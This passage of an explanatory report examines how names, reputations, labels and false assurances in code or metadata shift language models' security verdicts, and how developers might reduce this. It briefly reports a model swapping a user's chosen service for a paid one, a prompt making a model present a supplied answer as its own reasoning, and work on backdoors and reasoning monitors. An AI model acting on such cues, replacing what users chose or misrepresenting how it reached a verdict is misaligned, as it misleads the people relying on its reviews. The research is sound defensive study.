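| GPT-4o | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.74 → 0.69 | 69 → 88 |
| Deepcoder 14B | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 32 → 37 |
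| CodeGemma 7B | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.65 | 65 → 81 |

After the renaming, F1 fell for seven of the ten models, by 0.01 to 0.06. These drops are small compared with the effects of labels. GPT-4o still found nearly every flaw but raised more false alarms, so the original names had apparently helped it recognise harmless code. Scores for the three reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini) changed little. Johnson and colleagues did not report how much the scores vary between runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

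The drop also does not prove that models judged the code by its names. The benchmark is public, so models may have remembered some cases from training and failed to recognise them under the new names. Accurate names can also legitimately help a model read the code. To measure how far names mislead, the researchers would have had to add false ones, as Ullah and colleagues did.

Random variable names can make models more likely to accept programs. Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with strings of 24 random letters, and the judges became more lenient in 80% of comparisons. In Python, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 81% of the incorrect programs with the original names and 69% with the random ones. Its rejections of correct programs also fell, from 36% to 27%. When the researchers varied the length of the names for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names made it stricter, while names of two or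 more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. The researchers suggest that models may take long names as a sign of sophistication, but this is still a guess. Because the random names had no meaning, names must also affect verdicts through something other than their meaning.

In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models and two coding agents on 19 kinds of change that preserve a program's behaviour, including renaming identifiers and deleting comments. Here too, detection often got worse, but some changes improved it, which the researchers attribute to the removal of misleading surface cues. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, were especially unstable. Reasoning models did better on the original code but were more sensitive to the changes.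 This sensitivity seems at odds with the stability of the reasoning models on the OWASP cases, though most of the 19 changes went well beyond renaming.

None of these experiments put a company's name into an identifier. A vendor prefix on a function name suggests who wrote the function as well as what it belongs to. Its effect could be closer to that of an author's reputation than to that of a name like `non_vulnerable`.

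## When it is reasonable to rely on a name

Professionals who classify software also consider who made it. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) describes how researchers built a large collection of malicious and harmless Mac programs. When no antivirus engine had flagged a file, they looked for other signs that it was safe, such as a recognised signature combined with Apple's malware check, a widely trusted publisher, or an identifier belonging to part of Apple's system. A language model that treats a publisher's name as evidence that a file is safe does something similar.

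Large vendors ship many harmless programs and very little malware, so a file with a famous vendor's name is less likely than the average file to be malicious. Ignoring the name would discard useful information.

### The calculation

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to apply to odds. If 10% of files are malicious, the odds of malice are 1 to 9, and each piece of evidence multiplies them:

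new odds = old odds × (share of malicious files with the evidence ÷ share of harmless files with it)

Suppose a model finds code that opens a command line for a remote operator, and such code is 20 times as common in malicious files as in harmless ones. (The figures in this example are invented.) The odds that the file is malicious rise from their starting value of 1/9 to 1/9 × 20 = 20/9, a probability of 69%. Now suppose the company field names a famous vendor, and that name is ten times as common on harmless files as on malicious ones. The odds fall to 20/9 × 1/10 = 2/9, a probability of 18%.

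The file has gone from probably malicious to probably harmless, although its code is the same. If the figures are right, this reasoning is sound, but a reviewer who passes all such files will still miss the two in eleven that are malicious.

A file with an 18% probability of being malicious may still be worth flagging. If a false alarm does harm F and a missed malicious file does harm M, flagging does less expected harm whenever the probability of malice exceeds F / (F + M). This threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is about 9%, and the reviewer should flag the file despite its name.

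The name also matters less as the evidence from the code gets stronger. If that evidence favored malice by 2,000 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, the name would lower the probability of malice only from 99.6% to 96%.

### When attackers copy the name

Anyone can type a company's name into a file, so the factor of ten holds only while few attackers do it. The table shows what happens as attackers copy the name more often. It assumes 10,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a name that appears on 5% of the harmless ones. The last column is for the file with the suspicious code.

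| Malicious files with the name | Share of all files with the name that are harmless | Probability that the suspicious file is malicious |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 99% | 18% |
| 2.5% | 95% | 53% |
| 5% | 90% | 69% |
| 10% | 82% | 82% |

Once the name is equally common on malicious and harmless files, the probability returns to 69%, its value without the name. Nine in ten files with the name are still harmless, but that is also true of files in general. A name is therefore evidence that a file is harmless only if it is rarer on malicious files than on harmless ones. It is not enough that most files with the name are harmless. If attackers copy the name so often that it becomes more common on malicious files than on harmless ones, it is a reason for suspicion.

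Attackers copy names. MITRE records that one group disguised its BeaverTail malware as legitimate software, and that in another attack the AvosLocker ransomware file was named after the victim company. MITRE's *Behavioral Detection of Masquerading Across Platforms via Metadata and Execution Discrepancy* (2025) lists false file names, false internal metadata and misleading icons among the methods attackers use. One of its suggested checks compares a program's file name with the name in its metadata. This check treats the name as something to verify, but it would miss an attacker who forged both to match.

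Relying on a vendor's name also encourages attackers to use it, and the more the name lowers a triage system's risk estimate, the more they gain. The name may therefore be weaker evidence of safety once the system is in use than it was when measured beforehand.

Multiplying the two factors also assumes that the name is no more common on suspicious-looking malware than on other malware. That is doubtful, because attackers whose malware looks suspicious have the most reason to borrow a trusted name. The name could then be informative across all files but worthless for the ones a reviewer is unsure about. Multiplying can also give the name too little weight. A harmless program that looks suspicious may well be a security or remote-support product, and its maker's true name is then unusually informative.

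The calculation is the same for a valid signature, but attackers cannot so easily raise the share of malicious files that carry it.

### Flaws are different from malice

Companies with good reputations almost never ship malware on purpose, but they often ship flawed code. Shahriar and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser, 14 of them high-severity. Of the 187 function pairs in Liu and Gao's main comparison, 38 came from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and 26 from the Linux kernel. These counts don't measure the rate of flaws, since researchers search famous projects harder than obscure ones, but they show that code from a famous project can still be flawed.

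A careful company may still write fewer flaws than average. Suppose its name is half as common on flawed functions as on sound ones. If the evidence in the code puts the probability of a flaw at 69%, the name lowers it to 53%. The tenfold factor for malware would have lowered it to 18%, so a model that gives a vendor's name the same weight for vulnerabilities as for malware will greatly underestimate the probability of a flaw.

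The name does not help distinguish a flawed function from its repaired version. Both versions come from the same project, so the name appears equally often on each.

### Once the code is understood

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* begins with a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who make equally surprising claims about rocks. A listener who knows nothing else reasonably gives the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. The essay contrasts this with cases in which the speakers explain their reasoning. As the title suggests, a listener who can judge the argument itself learns little more from knowing who made it.

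Code is an unusually good example because a reviewer can read it directly. If `set_name` has no length check and no other part of the program limits the input, the function is vulnerable no matter who wrote it. But a model given only `set_name` can't determine whether the calling code checks the length. A careful company's name is then weak evidence that it does. Reading the calling code would be better, and an agent that can do so has little excuse for relying on the name.

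Malware is a partial exception, because the correct verdict can depend on a program's origin and purpose as well as its code. Verified evidence of origin can help, but a name that anyone could have typed helps much less.

### Do the experiments show bias?

Models often rely on the author's name even when they can see the code, but that is not necessarily unreasonable. Shahriar and colleagues accept that a changed verdict alone does not prove bias, since a beginner's name or an earlier warning might justify a closer look. But they argue that a closer look at harmless code should find nothing, so the false positive rate should not rise. In their experiment it rose almost as much as recall, and the extra flags often described flaws that did not exist. They add that an impressive author does not remove a flaw, yet when given such an author's name, models passed flawed functions they had previously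 flagged. They conclude that the models use context instead of reasoning about the code.

This argument rules out closer inspection, but a reviewer can also sensibly use context to adjust the starting probability of a flaw. A reviewer who looks no harder but starts from a higher probability will flag more flawed functions and more harmless ones. If the starting probability is lower, the reviewer will drop borderline flags, including correct ones. Bayes' rule predicts this shift in threshold.

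The size of the shifts doesn't settle the matter either. In the bell-curve model used for d′, multiplying the odds of a flaw by k should move the best threshold by

ln(k) / d′

standard deviations. The less a reviewer can learn from the code, the further the threshold should move. Llama 3.3's threshold moved by about 1.26 standard deviations between the contributor known for fast code and the newcomer known for slow code, and its d′ was about 0.16. This gives k ≈ 1.2. The shift would therefore be optimal for a reviewer who thought the odds of a flaw were only about 20% higher in the newcomer's code, and who allowed for being nearly unable to judge the code itself. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the same shift would require the odds to be about 12 times higher. It is doubtful that Llama makes any such allowance, but the data do not exclude it.

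The invented flaws are also weak evidence. Each answer had to include a location and an explanation, so a model that flagged a function because of its author still had to describe a flaw. Other models described the wrong flaw about as often in ordinary reviews.

Shahriar and colleagues' other results are harder to reconcile with sensible inference. Qwen, Claude and Gemini flagged fewer flawed functions when the request named no author than when it named either the impressive or the unimpressive one. If the author is unknown, the probability of a flaw should be an average over everyone who might have written the code. That average could be lower than the probability for each named author only if the usual author wrote safer code than both, which is hard to believe when one of them is an engineer from Google's Project Zero. Naming an author, whoever it was, seems to have affected the models'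 answers. GPT 5.2 and Mistral also flagged less code after a VULNERABLE label, which makes sense only if there was reason to think the label was false.

One further result may not be bias. In some requests, the researchers added a sentence saying that correct "safe" verdicts prevent needless delays. It contained no information about the code, yet it lowered recall in C and C++ by 25 points on average. Starting odds cannot explain this drop, but the harm from false alarms can, since a reviewer told that they cause delays should flag less code. A sentence about the damage from a missed flaw changed average recall by less than a point. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that this is because models already associate vulnerability detection with that danger.

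Liu and Gao's experiment gives better evidence because the models could check the claims in its notes. False assurances had the stronger effect, so Liu and Gao conclude that models examine a checkable claim more or less readily depending on whether it calls the code safe or vulnerable. This qualifies Shahriar and colleagues' account. When asked only to check the notes, DeepSeek Chat rejected most of the false assurances and just 2% of the true ones. It could usually tell them apart, but often did not do so during a review. Trusting a note is reasonable when checking it is impossible or difficult, but here the relevant lines were in the same function.

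The best evidence for the inference reading comes from general knowledge questions. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered correctly and added a statement supporting a wrong answer. Some prompts also gave the source's record, such as the percentage of earlier questions it had got right. The models followed the source more often when its record was better. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, so a tendency to please the user is probably not the main cause of the changed answers.

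Claude Opus 5 was much harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but it also rejected many good corrections. In a further test, half the questions were ones the models had first answered wrongly, and the added statement gave the right answer. Opus adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from a user and 27% when it came from a reliable source, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet.

These results show that models respond to reliability in the right direction, but they don't show that models respond by the right amount. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging a change of answer and do not claim that models follow it. They judge a change by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the answer turned out to be right. By that standard, a model could reasonably pass a malicious file with a forged name if it had seen only a short extract, but passing a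 visible flaw is harder to justify.

### Tests that could separate bias from inference

A method already exists for measuring how much a model should change its judgment in response to evidence. In tasks such as predicting how a negotiation would end, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence was with and without that outcome, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. Bayes' rule derives the last answer from the others, so the gap between the derived and stated answers measures the model's inconsistency. The study then added an opinion in support of the outcome, attributed either to a third party or to the user. A larger shift for the user than for the third party suggests that the model is deferring to the user rather than treating the opinion as evidence. The study found such shifts, which mostly increased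 the error of models that already overreacted to evidence.

For software, a tester could ask a model how likely a file is to be malicious without its name, how common the name is on malicious and on harmless files, and how likely the file is to be malicious with the name. A model that gave the figures in the worked example for the first two questions should answer 18% to the last. An answer of 5% would be an overreaction to the name, and 69% would mean that the name had no effect. The test measures only whether the answers are consistent, so a model that wrongly assumed nobody copies names could pass it.

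A tester would learn more by changing what the model is told about the name. The tester could say that, in this collection, the name is equally common on malicious and harmless files. A model that judges the name by its value as evidence should then ignore it, but should become more suspicious if told that the name is twice as common on malicious files. A model that kept trusting the name in both cases would be biased. Shapira and colleagues did something similar when they varied a source's record, but nobody seems to have tried it with vendor names on software.

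A further test would use only flaws that the model can already explain correctly. A name should barely change those verdicts, because the code provides enough evidence to decide. Data from Shahriar and colleagues tentatively suggest this. With a neutral request, four models found on average 91% of the flaws with a familiar pattern and 79% of those that require reasoning, and the code's stated author had about half as much effect on the first group. But a crude bias that changes only close decisions would produce the same result, so the tester would also need to ask the model for probabilities.

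### Using names to identify components

Names are much more reliable evidence of what a program contains than of whether it is secure. Companies need to know a program's contents for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product and their versions. Installed programs often come without one. *RelicBOM* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that recovers the list from Linux binaries. A language model reads the strings in a file and proposes components. Fixed rules that don't use a model then compare each proposal with the file's strings and its record of the libraries it loads, and keep, reclassify or drop the proposal.

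One example is `wcsinfo`, a program whose strings identify it as part of the Astrometry.net suite. The model correctly proposed Astrometry.net 0.93. It also proposed cfitsio, a related astronomy library whose name does not appear in the file's strings, and an early filter on the strings removed that proposal. The model inferred release 2.7 from the library name `libgsl.so.27`, but the 27 is an interface number, so the rules deleted the release and listed the library as one the program loads.

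Yu and colleagues tested the tool on 1,173 files whose components were missing from the reference lists that existing tools use. It identified the project behind 39.6% of the files. The other tools managed at most 0.3%, which is expected because they use those lists. Of the components the tool reported, 78.7% were correct, though one of the researchers judged about a third of them by hand. Without the rules, the tool would have identified 54.7% of the projects, but it would have reported 6.47 components per file instead of 1.10, many of them libraries that the program merely loads. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model should "propose, but not decide".

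The rules confirm that a file's text and structure support a name. They do not show that the text is accurate, since someone could plant a false product name in the strings. Even a correct name does not show that the file is safe. The copy of dnsmasq with seven added lines of backdoor code would still correctly count as dnsmasq.

The tool instead looks up the recovered name and release in a database of known vulnerabilities, so a famous name can lead to a warning. This works only if the file contains the name. In the test, 198 of the 1,173 files did not contain their project's name, so a program may include a component that the tool does not list.

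## Why models learn these cues and training does not fully remove them

A language model learns by predicting text, and training strengthens any feature that improves its predictions, even one that only tends to accompany the right answer. Researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning. A vendor's name can become a shortcut because famous vendors' programs are rarely malicious. An author's reputation or a "passed" label can become one in the same way.

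### How a cue gains weight

Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so on a logarithmic scale the pieces of evidence add up. A simple model of a reviewer that uses both the code and a cue is

ln(odds of a flaw) = b + s + w × z

Here b is the starting value, s is the evidence the reviewer finds in the code, z is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is not, and w is the cue's weight. Suppose the cue is fairly rare and, among flawed functions and among sound ones, has no connection with s. The weight that gives the best predictions is then close to the cue's log-likelihood ratio:

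w = ln(share of flawed functions with the cue ÷ share of sound functions with the cue)

If a careful company's name is half as common on flawed functions as on sound ones, w is ln(½), or about −0.69. The effect of that weight depends on how clear the code is:

| b + s, from the code alone | Probability of a flaw without the name | Probability with the name |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 62% | 45% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
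| 4 | 98% | 96% |

A reviewer that flags anything above 50% would change its verdict only on functions that the code alone puts between 50% and 67%.

Training sets the weight w through many small corrections. With the usual measure of error, each example changes w in proportion to (y − p) × z, where y is 1 for a flawed function and 0 for a sound one, and p is the predicted probability of a flaw. Suppose 1,000 training functions carry the name, and the probabilities the model predicts from the code alone add up to 300, but only 200 of the functions are flawed. The corrections push w down until the predictions for those functions add up to 200.

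The cue's weight stays at zero only if the predicted number of flaws among functions with the cue already equals the actual number. That happens if the name adds no information about flaws beyond what the code shows. It also happens if the model predicts flaws from the code so accurately that p is close to y every time, which leaves no error for the cue to correct.

Real models combine features in more complicated ways, and most of their training text has no security labels. It is also hard to guess whether a model will associate a large vendor's name with secure or flawed code, since security bulletins often mention large vendors' flaws. This may partly explain why some models flag more code after a reassuring cue. Later training can add to the problem. Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier research in which instruction tuning and training on human feedback introduced new biases.

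### Where the code leaves doubt

If cues fill gaps in a model's understanding, they should matter most for flaws that are hard to see. The experiments on author reputation fit this: reputation had about twice the effect on flaws that require step-by-step reasoning (16.97 points) as on flaws with a familiar pattern (8.58). Two of the researchers had sorted the 14 kinds of flaw into these groups independently and agreed on 13. Notes about passed or failed checks also had a larger effect on the flaws that require reasoning (13.90 points against 8.32). Shahriar and colleagues suggest that verdicts on these flaws lie closer to the boundary between "safe" and "vulnerable", where a small influence can change them, but they did not measure this.

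The sentence saying that correct "safe" verdicts prevent delays, paired with its counterpart about missed flaws, affected both groups almost equally, producing gaps of 25.72 and 24.81 points. A stronger cue would have this effect because it would also flip clearer verdicts.

Another possible explanation is that the two groups reacted equally because of the cue's direction rather than its strength. With a neutral request, four of the models already flagged about 91% of the pattern-like flaws, so an alarming cue could add few flags. A reassuring cue could remove many, and the sentence about delays worked almost entirely by removing them.

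Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They added one line saying that a person of a certain rank, such as a high-school student or a professor, thought a particular answer was right. Higher-ranked endorsers generally influenced the models more, whether the answer they endorsed was right or wrong.

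The models changed their answers most readily in mathematics, the most objective subject. Mammen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned caution from medical training data. A simpler explanation seems to be that the models were less sure of their mathematics answers. Without an endorsement, they got only 18% to 36% of the mathematics questions right, not much better than guessing among five options. On one of the two medical sets, they got 26% to 70% right. The experiment took each answer directly from the model's probabilities for the options, so even the models built for reasoning could not write out their working.

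### Safe code that looks dangerous

A model can be confident about code without understanding it. *The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud-computing company AWS, introduces the Deception Benchmark, a 2026 test that includes safe code resembling dangerous code. In one example, a web page puts a visitor's input into a database query, which looks like SQL injection, a classic flaw. But the query passes the input separately from the commands, so an attacker can't exploit it.

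The benchmark has 14,822 samples in 16 languages, of which 9,695 count towards the score. About half are vulnerable. AWS tested each sample on leading models while writing it and discarded those the models easily judged correctly. If reviewers disagreed about a label, AWS removed the sample from scoring instead of correcting the label. Humans checked 100 scored samples and found no label errors.

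With a direct request, the 12 models missed at most 5.2% of the vulnerable samples but flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe ones. AWS also tried a request for proof of an exploit. The table compares the two requests for four models, with discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) calculated from AWS's rates:

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% → 66.4% | 81.0% → 10.1% | 1.29 → 1.70 | −1.52 → 0.43 |
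| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% → 76.9% | 92.5% → 58.6% | 0.93 → 0.52 | −1.90 → −0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.8% → 83.6% | 95.7% → 32.5% | 1.16 → 1.43 | −2.30 → −0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% → 83.2% | 41.5% → 24.9% | 1.84 → 1.64 | −0.71 → −0.14 |

These models could tell vulnerable code from safe code to some degree, but when asked directly, they flagged almost anything that looked suspicious. AWS interprets this to mean that they "see a vulnerability pattern and stop reasoning". Claude Opus 5 did much better than the others, so newer models may depend less on the pattern, although GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the older GPT-5.4. The rates would be lower on ordinary code, since AWS selected samples that models found difficult. Each model had one attempt and no tools.

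A suspicious pattern is part of the program and therefore not a surface cue, but a model can use it as a shortcut in the same way. This complicates the comparison between kinds of flaw. A model that flags every `memcpy`, guarded or not, will catch the flaw in `set_name` whoever wrote the function. It will look resistant to the author's name, but only because it relies on a different shortcut. False positive rates for each kind of flaw would help to distinguish such shortcuts from real understanding.

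### Unrelated features and favourite brands

Shortcuts were a known problem in vulnerability detection before people used general-purpose chatbots for it. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2024) found that detectors trained for this purpose relied heavily on features unrelated to the flaws and could not tell flawed functions from their repaired versions. Such a detector can still score well if the same unrelated features appear in the test data.

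Risse also co-led a wider review, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues), which lists spurious correlations among nine common pitfalls in security research on language models. *Chasing Shadows* attributes these correlations to biased selection of training data or to shortcuts. According to the review, the risk is greater in large models because they can memorise subtle patterns unrelated to the cause. All 72 papers it examined had at least one of the nine pitfalls.

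Another pitfall in the review is that some detectors read only the first 512 tokens, or pieces of text, of each function, while about 49% of vulnerable functions are longer than that. If the flaw is in the part that was cut off, a detector trained to label the function as vulnerable can learn only shortcuts from the text that remains.

Brand preferences are easier to observe when models write code. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models for programs that need an outside service, such as speech recognition, without naming a provider. They measured how unevenly the models chose among providers with the Gini index:

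G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ ÷ (n × Σxᵢ)

where n is the number of providers and xᵢ is how often a model used the provider ranked i, starting with the least used. The index is 0 if a model uses all providers equally and approaches 1 if it nearly always uses one of many. With five providers, one chosen 96 times in 100 and the others once each, G is 0.76. The median across models and tasks was 0.80. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.60% of its answers.

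Some models also replaced a service the user had already chosen. When one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program built on the open-source tool Dragonfly, it rewrote the program to use a paid Google service. Warning the models against this in the request reduced the replacements but did not eliminate the bias.

These models date from 2024 or earlier. A preference for Google's services does not show that a model rates Google's code as safer, because Google's tools may simply appear more often in the code it learned from. The study does show that a brand can influence the code a model writes when nobody has asked about brands. The customer's identity can also affect the code. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the request named a US defence contractor. Both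 results concern how models write code, not how they judge it.

### Training on pairs that differ only in the cue

The most direct remedy is to remove the correlation between cues and flaws from the training data. A developer takes flawed and sound functions, makes one copy of each with the cue and one without, and gives both copies the same correct label. The cue is then equally common on flawed and sound functions, so its likelihood ratio is 1 (a logarithm of 0), and it does not help the model tell them apart in this data.

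This requires reliable labels, edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged, and a list of cues, which can never be complete. A model trained on pairs that vary the company field learns nothing directly about copyright lines, e-mail addresses or claims of an earlier review. Developers also can't assume that training on one wording will carry over to another, given that Mistral Small 3 reacted in opposite directions to a VULNERABLE label and a failed check. Risse and Böhme found the same limit in older detectors, where training on altered code helped only with the specific alterations used in training.

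A model can also rely on other details that correlate with the vendor's name. If the pairs change "Microsoft Corporation" in the company field but keep Microsoft's usual file paths and function prefixes, the model can still use those to predict the answer. Removing every trace of the vendor would solve this, but some traces affect how the program behaves. The SolarWinds backdoor, for instance, ran only inside a program with a particular name.

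Additional training may also leave the old association in the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Forgetting facts is a different goal from ignoring a name, but a model could likewise stop showing an association in the situations it was trained on and still show it elsewhere.

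### Penalising dependence on the cue

A developer can instead leave the correlation in the data and penalise the model for using it. The quantity that training tries to minimise becomes

prediction error + λ × average of [f(C, S) − f(C′, S)]²

where f is now the predicted probability of a flaw, C and C′ are contexts that differ only in the cue, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term compares the model with itself, so it needs pairs but no labels. That is a real advantage, because unlabelled code is plentiful and confirmed flaws are not.

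A simple approximation shows why some dependence remains. Suppose the prediction error grows as a × (w − w₀)² when the cue's weight w moves away from w₀, the weight that predicts best, and the penalty is λ × w². The sum is smallest at

w = w₀ × a ÷ (a + λ)

When λ is nine times a, a tenth of the original weight remains. No finite penalty reduces the weight to zero as long as the cue helps prediction. Raising λ has a drawback in a real model, because the model can also lower the penalty by giving nearly the same answer for every function.

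The penalty also covers only the cues in the pairs. Once the penalty shrinks the weight of the company field, the model's predictions for that company's files are slightly wrong again. Training will then increase the weight of any unpenalised feature that corrects these errors, such as a file path.

Penalizing models for using any context outside the code would avoid the need for a complete list of cues, but it would also discourage them from using information they need. In 2,707 of the Deception Benchmark's samples, the correct verdict depends on text outside the code. The same code may be exploitable in one installation and safe in another where a network rule blocks the attack. Models already do badly on these samples because they flag the code and ignore the rule, and such a penalty would teach them to ignore it more consistently. Developers therefore have to build the pairs so that the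 penalty distinguishes a network rule that is in force from a comment claiming that one exists.

### Suppressing the cue inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, offers a way to change a model's behavior without retraining it. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model reads. A concept often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so researchers could in principle find the direction for "reputable vendor" and subtract it.

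No published study appears to have traced a security verdict to a vendor's name inside a model and then suppressed the name's effect, so there are no before-and-after figures for this case. The nearest work concerns expertise. Mammen and colleagues wrote correct answers to the same questions in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without naming either. For each layer, they computed

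v = average activations for the professor's style − average activations for the student's style

and subtracted v while the model answered new questions. When a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer, the subtraction moved accuracy back towards its level without any endorsement. Mammen and colleagues show the size of the recovery only in a chart. They report no comparison with random directions, so disturbing the activations in some other way might also have helped.

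Their other results show that such a deletion could also stop a model from using correct advice. On medical exam questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54% of the time without help, 19% when a physician endorsed a wrong answer, and 92% when a physician endorsed the right one. If the model ignored physicians completely, it would avoid the drop to 19% but would no longer reach 92% when the physician was right.

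Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, measured the effect of a different cue. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user intended harm. They traced the fall to an internal feature associated with refusing requests, and steering the model away from that feature raised accuracy to 93%. They describe the work as preliminary. The feature presumably also helps the model refuse requests that it should refuse, so suppressing it everywhere would be risky.

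Both interventions had an identifiable target, which an authority cue may not always provide. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, selected general-knowledge questions that DeepSeek-14B answered correctly until the request said that an expert favoured a wrong option. They copied activations from the run without the expert into the run with the expert, and measured how much of the original preference returned:

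R = (m_patched − m_hinted) ÷ (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the expert's answer, so R is 1 if the copied activations fully restore the preference. Seven tests checked for a place in the model where R was higher for questions the expert had changed than for comparable questions the expert had not. A broad scan suggested some candidates, but these failed on new questions. The effect may be spread across the model, or these methods may be unable to find it.

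The same researchers did find a direction that affects security verdicts. Removing a direction linked to identifying a vulnerability changed DeepSeek-14B's verdict on 15 of 59 tasks, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11. However, that direction is related to the vulnerability rather than to a reason for trusting the code.

This remedy also has trouble with cues that nobody has listed. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) in 16 small models. A direction built from general questions worked no better than random ones. One built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. A model that reviews code for security might keep its score on safe-or-vulnerable labels and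 still write worse explanations.

Finer interventions that target individual neurons may become possible. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. If so, finding the neurons that respond to a vendor should be easier than researchers once thought. Removing what those neurons contribute is harder. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. One neuron they describe supplies "John" in two unrelated facts, about a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. A neuron for "Microsoft" would probably also serve many purposes, including helping the reviewer identify the library it is looking at.

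### Whether written reasoning reveals the cue

Models' explanations do not always disclose that a name influenced the verdict, so a person cannot rely on them to decide which verdicts to discount. Li and colleagues cite two 2025 publications, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, among the evidence that plausible reasoning can omit or misrepresent what produced an answer. For example, when GPT 5.2 reported a nonexistent pointer problem under the famous engineer's name, its explanation did not mention the engineer, although the ten-word limit left little room for both.

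In the experiment with expert endorsements, 73% of the written reasoning in a small selected set mentioned the expert. Li and colleagues point out that a mention does not show how the endorsement affected the model. The reasoning might name the expert and dismiss the opinion even if the opinion still influenced the model's answer.

A second model, acting as a monitor, correctly sorted all 22 test cases by whether the expert had changed them. But it had the correct answer, which someone reviewing unfamiliar code would not have, and a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

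Judging security explanations was harder. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, another model's reasoning and verdict, and the reference answer. Of 34 incorrect analyses written by three models, the jury labelled only 4 as incorrect. In one case it accepted a claim that hidden zero characters in a text would make a program copy too much. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same zero, so the claimed overflow cannot happen. A reader who accepts such an explanation is unlikely to suspect that the verdict came from something else.

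A model can write convincing reasoning after being given the answer. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) includes instructions that give a model the correct classification of a security alert and ask for an analysis written as if the model had worked it out from the evidence. A further prompt is used to score the analysis and disqualify it if it reveals that the model knew the answer. The resulting analysis may describe the evidence accurately, but it cannot describe how the model reached the classification, because the instructions supplied it.

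Changing the cue and repeating the request tests the model's reliance on the cue more directly, because the test does not depend on the model's own account. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction for an imagined university that uses DeepSeek-14B as a tutor. On their evidence, the university could use the monitor to flag answers where an expert's name had changed the model's answer in similar cases, but should not show students the written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

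## What reduces the effect, and how much remains

Most companies that use a model to review code cannot retrain it, and retraining would probably leave some of a cue's influence in place anyway. They can still change what the model receives, add a step before or after its verdict, or settle some questions without it. One way to compare such measures is

residual share = effect of the cue with the measure ÷ effect without it

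A share of 0 means the measure removed the effect, 1 means it did nothing, and anything above 1 means it increased the effect. The figure can mislead if a study tests only flawed code. A measure that made the model flag every function would score 0, because no cue could change a verdict, but the reviews would be useless.

### Telling the model to ignore the cue

The simplest measure is to add a sentence to the model's instructions. Shahriar and colleagues note that PR-Agent already warns the model that commit messages and descriptions may be unreliable, but leaves them in the prompt. They tested two such instructions against false metadata that combined several reassuring cues. The short one told the model to judge only the code's logic and to disregard metadata and comments. The detailed one also listed the places where a cue might appear, warned that the person submitting the code had written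 the text in all of them, and named claims to disregard, such as passed checks or a good reputation.

The table gives the percentage of flawed functions that each model flagged without the metadata but passed with it. The last column shows the percentage that remains under the detailed instruction.

| Model | No instruction | Short instruction | Detailed instruction | Residual share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
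| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 88% | 88% | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 | 97% | 87% | 69% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 83% | 49% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 89% | 87% | 68% | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 75% | 64% | 39% | 0.52 |
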